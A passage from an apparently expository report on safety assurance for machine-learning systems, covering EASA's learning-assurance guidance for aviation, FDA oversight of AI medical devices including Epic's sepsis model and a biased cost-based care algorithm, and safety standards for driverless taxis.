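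The number of boxes grows quickly. Dividing six quantities, such as distance, glide angle, sideways offset, visibility, and the height and direction of the sun, into ten intervals each makes a million boxes. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% in every box would take about 300 independent, error-free images per box, or 300 million in total. An applicant will therefore have to merge boxes or argue that neighbouring ones behave alike, and could then miss a dangerous combination of conditions.

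In the second step, data management, engineers collect and label the images, record their origin, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing. The task determines how precise the labels must be. If one pixel covers 0.02 degrees, a label that is one pixel off misplaces a runway corner 3 kilometres away by about a metre. As with SMIRK's pedestrian figures, all images of a given runway should go into the same set.

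In the third step, training, EASA expects applicants to manage the trade-off between statistical bias and variance. A model with high bias is too simple and makes the same mistakes whatever images it learns from. A model with high variance is so flexible that training it on a different selection of images would have produced noticeably different answers. Developers can estimate the variance by training the network several times on different samples and comparing the results.

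The fourth step, verifying the trained model, completes the first V. Engineers test the network on images not used in training, alter the images to measure robustness, and check that the tests cover the whole domain. If any of these checks fails, they return to the data or the training.

The fifth step is implementation on the aircraft computer. Engineers usually train networks on powerful graphics processors, but the aircraft has less memory and electrical power. They may round the weights, merge operations and translate the model for a different chip, and each change can alter the model's outputs. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) deals with this step for a model that estimates a helicopter's weight.

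Finally, engineers verify the implementation. They repeat the tests on the aircraft computer, compare its outputs with the original model's, and check whether each output arrives in time. The traditional rules are useful again here because a frozen model is an exact list of operations and numbers. Engineers can trace code to it under DO-178C and check the chip under DO-254, the equivalent standard for hardware. The second V can therefore give strong evidence that the aircraft runs the model its designers trained, but the evidence that this model is good enough has to come from the first V.

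### Two joint projects and eight landings

EASA developed much of this with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that specialised in autonomous flight. Their first project, on which EASA published a report in 2020, examined a network for visual landing guidance. The second, which lasted ten months and ended in May 2021, used a network that spots other aircraft. According to EASA, it covered topics that the first had left out, including the steps on the aircraft computer.

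A press release in AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) announced that the two projects had investigated every step of the W-shaped learning assurance process, "opening the door" to certification of the first systems that assist a pilot. Investigating a step falls well short of completing it for a product. EASA's concept paper includes the landing system among its use cases but describes the guidance as only "partially applied" to them. It also states that its objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

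The projects were also not an independent test. The public version of the second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), lists six authors from EASA and seven from Daedalean. One of the six, Guillaume Soudain, also wrote the concept paper. Working with a company kept the guidance close to real engineering. But a process that a regulator and an applicant design together around the applicant's product will probably suit that product and may be harder for other companies to follow.

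The landing system finds a runway from far away and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it until touchdown. The FAA studied the system in flight tests in Florida in March 2021, with FAA staff on board an aircraft from Avidyne, an avionics company (AVweb, 2022). The FAA published its 140-page report on the tests, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, in May 2022.

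Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) presents the company's video of eight landings on one day. The video labels each runway "trained" or "untrained", depending on whether it appeared in the network's training data. This comparison is useful because a system for general aviation will be used at thousands of airfields that its developers never photographed.

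Eight landings are far too few to measure reliability. Even if the guidance was correct on all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 31% per landing ($1 - 0.05^{1/8}$), and higher for the runways it was not trained on. A day of flights in Florida also doesn't test the system in snow or low winter sun. Such tests can show that the system works outside the laboratory and expose gross faults.

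### How far test results carry over

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform on new data as it did on the data its developers used. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse it may do. For a network that its developers froze before the test, the simplest version is Hoeffding's inequality. If $\hat{r}$ is the error rate on $n$ independent test images and $r$ the true error rate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

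$$r \le \hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.0039. A network that errs on 1% of the test images therefore has a true error rate of at most about 1.4%, at 95% confidence.

But successive pictures from one approach are not independent. Suppose the 100,000 images came from 500 approaches. A cautious assessor would treat the average error on each approach as one observation, so $n$ falls to 500, the last term grows to 0.055, and the guarantee weakens from 1.4% to 6.5%. If the 500 approaches were to only 20 runways, the assessor might reasonably set $n$ to 20.

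Bounds based on the training data are weaker still, because training selects a model that happens to do well on those particular images. If it chooses from $M$ possible models, the bound has to hold for all of them at once:

$$r \le \hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Choosing from 1,000 models loosens the bound only slightly. With 100,000 independent images, the last term rises from 0.0039 to 0.0070. But a small network with a million 8-bit weights can take $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln M$ is about 5.5 million and the last term is 5.3. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is below 531%, which is true of any model. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 1.1 billion independent images. Newer bounds account for how training selected the model and can be much tighter, but the error rates they guarantee still tend to be one percent or more.

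Acceptable failure rates are far lower in aviation than in the earlier cases, and the authorities, rather than the developers, set most of the acceptance criteria. For large aeroplanes, the limits are about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one hazardous failure per ten million, and one major failure per 100,000. If a landing system were allowed to give misleading guidance in one approach in 100,000, reducing the margin of error to that size with Hoeffding's inequality would take 15 billion independent approaches. Even if the system made no errors, the 3/n rule would require 300,000.

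These bounds assume that new images come from the same mix of situations as the old ones, so they do not apply if conditions change. They also limit only the average error, which can be low despite failures at snow-covered runways.

Designers can make up part of the shortfall in test evidence by adding a second, independent system. Suppose 500 test approaches without an error show that the camera misleads the pilot in at most 0.6% of approaches. If a comparison with satellite navigation misses one such error in 1,000, the pilot is misled in at most about 6 approaches in a million, which meets the target. This calculation holds only if the camera and the satellite comparison fail for unrelated reasons, and the comparison's miss rate needs its own evidence. Relying on satellite navigation also limits the camera's benefit, because the safety argument is weakest where satellite signals fail and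 a camera would be most useful.

EASA recognised that the methods were incomplete and managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find ways for applicants to comply with learning assurance. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the consortium's members as Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied topics including generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA has also chosen to limit the criticality of the AI systems it will accept at first, which makes sense because nobody can yet support the strictest targets with data.

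### How much authority the pilot keeps

EASA classifies AI by how authority is divided between the system and its user. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The table adds hypothetical examples from landing and sublevels that a flight school's head of training explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
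|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without a direct user or a link to decisions | Sorts camera images after the flight |
| 1A | Assists a person | Shows the runway's position on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Recommends landing or going around |
| 2A, 2B | Cooperates or collaborates with a person, and acts automatically under human oversight | Flies the approach while the pilot supervises |
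| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it | Lands while someone on the ground watches |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it | Lands with nobody able to intervene |

A low level does not always mean low risk. A Level 1A display leaves every decision to the pilot, but a pilot in haze who trusts a wrong runway position may fly into the ground. EASA therefore also considers how serious a failure would be, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The pilot needs time to notice the error, an independent way to recognise it, and a safe alternative. On approach, the alternative is usually to climb away and try again, which becomes harder as the aircraft descends.

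The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, this position would exclude Level 2 systems and probably most deep networks. The association's concern that pilots cannot tell why a system gave its answer is reasonable, but an explanation on a screen may come too late to help at 50 metres above the runway. An independent check that warns the pilot would often be more useful.

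Sources differ on EASA's timetable for AI. The flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Weitering wrote in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) that EASA's roadmap projected human-AI teaming (Level 2) this decade. Both sources put full autonomy at about 2050.

### Ethics, security and monitoring

EASA includes an ethics assessment in the approval process. According to slides in EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, applicants must avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias through data or models. For Level 2 systems, they must also ensure the system does not manipulate its users, encourage addiction or create emotional attachment. The concept paper adds a long questionnaire, which EASA adapted from the EU's general checklist for trustworthy AI.

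As with the power-grid detector, the training data for a runway camera can put some people at a disadvantage even if it contains no people. If most training images show well-marked runways in rich countries, the guidance may be worse at remote airstrips, where pilots have fewer other aids. An applicant could test this by reporting results for each type of runway, which the boxes of the first step already require in principle. On a different question of fairness, the pilots' association wants pilots to control the flight data they generate and to share in any commercial benefit from it.

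The concept paper has a separate chapter on security, with objectives adjusted to the level of risk. A landing camera is exposed because anyone can paint marks or place lights on the ground near an airfield. An attacker could also poison the training data earlier, through images from outside suppliers. A conventional security review would protect the aircraft's computers and networks, but an attacker can put a false runway marking in the camera's view without access to either. The industry's report on information security for aviation AI is not due until the end of 2026, so applicants have had little shared advice on such attacks.

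EASA's proposed rules would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace after a system's release. Certified systems could not learn in flight. Developers would retrain them on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The certification evidence would therefore apply to a fixed model, but corrections would take longer.

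Monitoring should be easier for landing guidance than for the pedestrian and obstacle detectors in the earlier cases. After each landing, engineers can compare the camera's estimates with the aircraft's recorded position, which gives them a correct answer for almost every image. Traffic detection is harder to check. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, so engineers can count how many of these aircraft the camera missed. Aircraft without a transmitter leave no such record, and they are the ones pilots most need a camera to detect.

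### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA published its first proposal for binding rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It drafted the proposal in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act, which leaves most of the regulation of aircraft to aviation law. The proposal sets out a general framework for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal will apply this framework to particular fields of aviation.

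Neither is law yet. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. The technical guidance has progressed faster than the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The consultation ended on 12 August.

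Companies can apply for approval before the rules are final. EASA wrote in its AI roadmap that it was already using the concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design when existing rules do not fit. This lets the agency learn from real applications, but two applicants could face different requirements, and outsiders may find it hard to compare those requirements.

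The missing practical detail should come from ED-324, known in the US as ARP6983. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (US) has worked on AI since 2019. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set a publication target of June 2026 for the standard. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target of 31 December. The industry expects EASA to accept the standard as a means of compliance, which would give companies that follow it a recognised way to meet the rules.

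Much will still be open to interpretation after publication. EUROCAE plans to issue the supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027, about a year later than the committee had planned for the use cases. Early applicants will therefore have to decide for themselves how much data is enough, and the mathematics is least useful for answering that question.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, sets no dates for approving any kind of AI. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and favours starting with learned systems. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA also intended to issue a policy statement in late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early and discuss a path to certification.

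US researchers have explored Overarching Properties, an alternative to following a fixed process. The applicant argues directly that engineers defined the intended function correctly, that the system performs it, and that nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm. This approach resembles a safety case and gives more freedom than the W-shaped process, but the last claim is especially hard to support for a network whose weights nobody can interpret. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

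## Medical devices: approving software that will change, and watching it in hospitals

EASA proposes to certify a fixed model and send each retrained version through a change process. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker seek approval for a plan for future changes together with the product. The maker can then release retrained versions without returning to the agency, as long as it follows the approved plan.

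This makes it more important to know how devices perform in hospitals, but there is little evidence about this. Some widely used hospital software also never went through FDA review, including a model from the records company Epic that missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis in an independent test.

### Routes to market and the risk file

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often involves no clinical trial. If no comparable product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA may set special controls for all later devices of that type. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

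Whatever the route, makers normally manage risk under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. It follows much the same steps as Guide 51, but the maker must also keep collecting information after release. The maker can also weigh a remaining risk against the medical benefit, so a chemotherapy pump can be acceptable at a level of risk that would be too high for a thermometer.

As in Guide 51, the probability of harm depends partly on whether someone can still prevent it. Suppose an intensive-care monitor misses 10% of emergencies and nurses notice 80% of those in time. Patients then go without prompt help in 2% of emergencies. That figure could double on a busier ward, even with the same software.

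ISO 14971 predates most medical AI, so the FDA also recommends a supplement, AAMI CR34971, on applying it to machine learning. In 2021 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten brief principles of good machine learning practice, which contain no thresholds. Under these principles, makers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data independent, and test the device under clinically relevant conditions. They should also assess how well clinicians and the model perform together, and monitor the model after release.

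### What the draft guidance adds

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes the evidence a maker should submit. Such guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignores it has to justify another approach.

Much of the draft concerns data. The maker should name the clinics that supplied the data, explain how experts determined the correct answers, and show that the test data are independent of the training data, for instance because they come from different clinics. The FDA warns that a model can learn irrelevant cues. If doctors place a ruler beside suspicious moles before photographing them, a skin-cancer model may learn to recognise rulers, and test images taken the same way will not expose the error.

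The FDA also wants results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinic and equipment. These subgroups need to be large enough for statistically reliable results only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. This keeps studies affordable but can leave subgroup results imprecise. If a device detects 90% of emergencies in a subgroup of 40 patients, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way.

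Misunderstanding a model is also a risk. A doctor may not know that it performs worse on one subtype of a disease, or that someone at the hospital has changed its alert threshold. The risk assessment should therefore cover installation, maintenance and the interpretation of results.

The draft lists data poisoning, theft of models or data, and inputs designed to deceive the model as security threats. The power-grid and train teams argued that deliberate attacks were unlikely and excluded them. US law imposes cybersecurity duties on makers of connected medical devices, so they have less room to make that argument.

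The draft is weakest on monitoring. The FDA recognises that premarket testing may not fully control the risks from data drift and other changes in use. But it generally doesn't require makers to submit a monitoring plan with a 510(k) application, unless the rules for that type of device require one. The FDA is therefore least likely to see such a plan before approval for devices that take the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do.

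### A retraining plan for a patient monitor

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve device changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a maker's plan include a description of each change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts.

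One of the FDA's examples is software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while preserving its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects. The FDA's example has letters in place of numbers, so the table below uses hypothetical values to illustrate a fuller plan.

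| Part of the plan | Entry for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | Retrain at most once a year, with the same input signals and purpose; give every hospital the same version |
| Data | Collect new recordings; take test recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data, and keep them from the developers |
| Retraining | Keep the network's structure; start after 5,000 new patients or when data drift appears |
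| Acceptance criteria | Significantly fewer false alarms; sensitivity less than 3 percentage points below the original device's |
| Release | Tell users what changed and how the new version performed; track incidents by version; return to the old version if misses rise |
| Benefits and risks | Fewer needless alarms, against the risk of more misses overall or in small groups of patients |

The sensitivity criterion is a non-inferiority test. It does not require the new model to be as good as the old one, only that the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. Suppose both versions process the same $n$ emergencies. Let $b$ be the number that only the original detects and $c$ the number that only the new one detects. The estimated change in sensitivity is $(c-b)/n$, and the lower end of its approximate 95% confidence interval is

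$$\frac{c-b}{n} - 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

With 1,000 emergencies, $b = 40$ and $c = 30$, the new model is 1 point worse and the lower limit is −2.6 points, so the model passes. With 300 emergencies and the same proportions ($b = 12$, $c = 9$), the limit is −4.0 points and the model fails. The plan should therefore fix the size of the test as well as the margin.

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which limits how much performance can be lost over several updates. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each lost 2 points could all pass and leave the monitor 10 points worse.

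Passing does not guarantee that patients benefit. Suppose nurses respond in time to 85% of alarms at first and to 92% once there are fewer false ones. Even if sensitivity fell from 90% to 89%, the share of emergencies that get a timely response to an alarm would rise from 76.5% to 81.9%. If the nurses behaved as before, the share would fall slightly. The maker can't tell from recorded data which will happen, so it would have to observe nurses using the new version.

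### Abandoning a change

If a retrained model fails a criterion and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the plan should require the maker to record the failure and not release the change. FDA allows a retest when an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment.

A maker could misuse this exception by testing new models until one passes. A model whose true loss equals the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test. If the maker trained 20 such models and tested each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass would be $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. Reviewers should therefore ask how many attempts the maker made, and the plan should limit the number allowed.

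Some successful changes also fall outside the plan. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this without a new application, because the approved plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a planned change to ventilator software needs a new application because the maker has to change how it determines the correct answers during testing, even though the purpose is the same.

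If a maker departs from its approved plan, the device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it. But the maker judges first whether a change fits the plan, and the FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under it. Oversight therefore relies heavily on honest records and inspections. The FDA's examples are all hypothetical, so they do not show how often makers abandon changes or whether updated devices help patients more.

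The agency will also consider plans for models that update themselves or adapt to one hospital. Local adaptation could correct for differences between patients, but it creates more versions to monitor, and two hospitals using the same product could get different results for the same patient.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records in the US, offered hospitals a model that recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The company had developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

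Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They applied it to 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

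At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases but raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Even if staff saw only the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it flagged. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

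The 18% is a heavy alert burden for a condition that occurred in 7% of stays, but *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites it as though the model had raised too few alerts. Lowering the threshold would have caught more cases but added to that burden.

The test covered one academic hospital system, and Epic objected that it left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. The exact figures may therefore not apply at other hospitals. But a hospital that relied on the developer's results would not have known how much tuning it needed.

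Part of the gap probably came from how Epic defined the onset of sepsis, which it tied to the time when clinicians intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time using scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

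Drift made the problem worse. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, sepsis alerts across 24 US hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Many of the new patients had fevers and breathing problems but not necessarily bacterial sepsis. Michigan's hospital had a committee responsible for such models, which allowed it to switch the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

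STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. These changes address the known flaws, but each hospital still needs evidence that its version works.

The FDA did not review the original model before hospitals adopted it. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that the professional using the software can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That is hard to do with a proprietary risk score. In September 2022 the FDA published guidance listing software that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a regulated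 device. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a different product, Sepsis ImmunoScore.

The FDA revised its decision-support guidance in 2026. According to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026), the most consequential change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version reserved the exemption from review for software that offered several options. The 2026 version is more lenient, which makes local testing more important for products that no longer need review.

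### Cost in place of illness

A badly chosen label can also produce racial bias, even when the model predicts that label accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied a commercial tool that helped a large academic hospital choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the tool to predict each patient's healthcare costs.

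Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care. The tool learned this difference as a difference in need. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need because sick people usually need more treatment.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Black patients had to be sicker for the hospital to enroll them automatically. At the score that triggered enrollment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

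A conventional fairness test might have missed this, because the tool's predictions matched its own label, cost, about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

They then trained new models, changing only the label. When the model predicted active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. Working with the tool's manufacturer on data from about 3.7 million patients, they also tested a label that combined health and cost. Among patients with equal scores, the combined label reduced the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

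These results come from patient records, so they show better selection but not yet better health. They also show that choosing a better label is one of the easiest ways to reduce harm, since the fix required no new kind of patient data. An FDA reviewer who asks how a maker determined the correct answers should also ask whether those answers measure what the patient needs.

### Recalls and injury reports

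Once a device is on sale, US makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Researchers have begun to use these reports and the agency's recall records to study AI devices.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, in 182 events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation.

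The two groups of devices also differ in other ways, so this association does not prove that clinical trials would have prevented the recalls. A recall can involve a software correction rather than removal from hospitals, and the fault may lie outside the model. Still, the number of early recalls suggests that premarket review missed problems that soon appeared in use.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 adverse-event reports, made between 2010 and 2023, to a sample of 823 devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five products, so the other 800-plus devices accounted for fewer than 20 reports. It is unlikely that nearly every AI device worked almost without incident for years, so most failures probably never reached the adverse-event database.

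The reporting system for medical devices suits broken equipment better than wrong predictions. A nurse will notice when a pump stops, but if a model misses a tumour, the doctor may find it a year later and never connect the delay with the software. Even when someone files a report, they may leave out what the AI did. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that about a quarter might involve the AI and that another third contained too little information to tell.

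According to a Reuters investigation in February 2026, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving a navigation system for sinus surgery before its maker added AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, and the count alone doesn't show how much of the increase is due to the AI rather than wider use of the device or more diligent reporting.

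The database does not record how often hospitals use a device, so its reports alone cannot give a failure rate. Ten reports would be alarming after 1,000 uses but might not be after ten million. Reports would be much more useful if they included the software version, the input, the model's output and the clinician's final decision. The version is especially important because, under the FDA's plans for pre-approved changes, a single product name may cover several models over time.

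### Testing in the hospital

Hospitals could detect many failures by comparing predictions with what later happened to their patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% used predictive models. Of those that did, 79% got models from the supplier of their health records system, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias.

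Federal figures for 2024 are higher, with roughly four in five hospitals checking for accuracy and three in four for bias. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own answers and contain little information about the quality of the checks.

Testing also takes staff and money that small hospitals may lack. If a hospital with 100 sepsis cases a year measured a sensitivity of 33%, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, and far larger for any subgroup. Hospitals with similar patients could pool their results, but the supplier is often better placed to organise this because it already serves all of them.

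RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to create specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

### The rules in late 2026

The FDA has made more progress on planned changes than on monitoring. Its guidance on change plans is final, but its broader lifecycle guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to the FDA's page for the document. An FDA agenda places the final version on its lower-priority B-list. Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, told MedTech Dive that staff were reviewing comments on the draft. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the guidance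 priorities for fiscal 2027.

Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have required device makers to follow ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices. The change brings US requirements closer to those of other countries and replaces the term "risk analysis" with "risk management".

The FDA has also asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use, as Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with questions about risk assessment, testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Generative AI devices are harder to monitor because a written answer can be wrong in many more ways than an alarm.

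### Adding ethical risks

ISO 14971 focuses on injury and damage to health, so a maker can follow it and still give little attention to privacy or equal treatment. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to include these concerns. A panel of experts rates the likelihood $l$ and severity $s$ of each risk and combines them into a score $q$. The panel also sets a limit for each ethical requirement, such as transparency or non-discrimination.

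The choice of formula can change which errors get priority. A rare but grave error ($l = 0.1$, $s = 0.9$) ranks above a frequent but minor one ($l = 0.6$, $s = 0.2$) if the panel averages the two numbers (0.50 against 0.40), but below it if the panel multiplies them (0.09 against 0.12). The formula $l \cdot s^2$ puts the grave error first again. The panel should therefore choose its formula before it sees the scores.

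A table of weights then links risks to requirements. If $m_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between requirement $i$ and risk $j$, the system meets the requirement when

$$\frac{\sum_j m_{ij}\,q_j}{\sum_j m_{ij}} \le c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the panel's limit. Software searches for the highest risk scores that still satisfy every limit, so that the panel can see how much reduction it needs.

The left side is an average, which is a weakness because low scores can offset a high one. Suppose three equally weighted risks bear on non-discrimination, with scores of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05. Their average is 0.30, so they meet a limit of 0.30 even though one is severe. A separate limit for each risk would prevent this.

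Brayé and colleagues tested the method on 810 randomly generated problems and compared the performance of three solvers. They did not apply it to a real device in these tests, so the results concern computing performance rather than patient safety. Kandikatla and Radeljić's SMART+ framework is broader. It combines safety, monitoring and accountability with privacy, fairness and other principles, and assigns checks to every stage from setting objectives to maintenance. They base it on existing guidelines and published failures such as Epic's, and present it as a conceptual framework rather than the result of a trial on devices.

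## Driverless taxis: risk management on public roads

Driverless taxis leave a better record of their failures in use than medical devices do. US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo, the largest of them, also publishes how many miles its cars drive.

Driverless taxis face looser rules before release than medical devices do. No federal agency approves an automated driving system before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, some states such as California issue permits, and NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Companies therefore make most decisions about acceptable risk themselves.

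### Four standards and a school bus

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a school bus that has stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. The taxi has to stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the arm. It can fail for several reasons, and different standards cover them.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that corrupts the braking command. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity ($S$, from 1 to 3), exposure ($E$, from 1 to 4) and controllability ($C$, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard sets this out in a table, but the table amounts to a sum:

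$$S + E + C = 7,\ 8,\ 9,\ 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{ASIL A, B, C, D}.$$

A hazard requires only ordinary quality management if its scores for severity ($S$), exposure ($E$) and controllability ($C$) add up to too little for levels A to D. Losing the brakes in town can kill ($S=3$), and cars drive in town all the time ($E=4$). If a driver could usually still stop the car another way ($C=2$), the sum would be 9, which requires level C. With nobody at the wheel, $C$ rises to 3 and the sum to 10, so the same fault requires level D, which has the strictest rules for design and testing.

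ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though every part works as designed. For example, low sun might make a red light hard to detect, or a driving rule might be wrong for the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system to address known hazards and search for unknown ones until the residual risk meets their acceptance criterion.

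ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components. If the taxi missed the stop arm because its training images rarely showed one from the side, the cause is in the data, and checking for broken parts would not reveal it. The standard calls for data requirements, evidence about the trained model and an argument connecting the two, much as AMLAS does.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark, but it requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and the organisation that runs it, including maintenance and remote staff. A safety case for the school bus detector alone would not cover a remote worker wrongly telling the taxi that a bus is not loading children. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to specific claims. If the claim is that the taxi stays stopped in 99.9% of encounters with school buses, the operator has to count encounters as well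 as violations.

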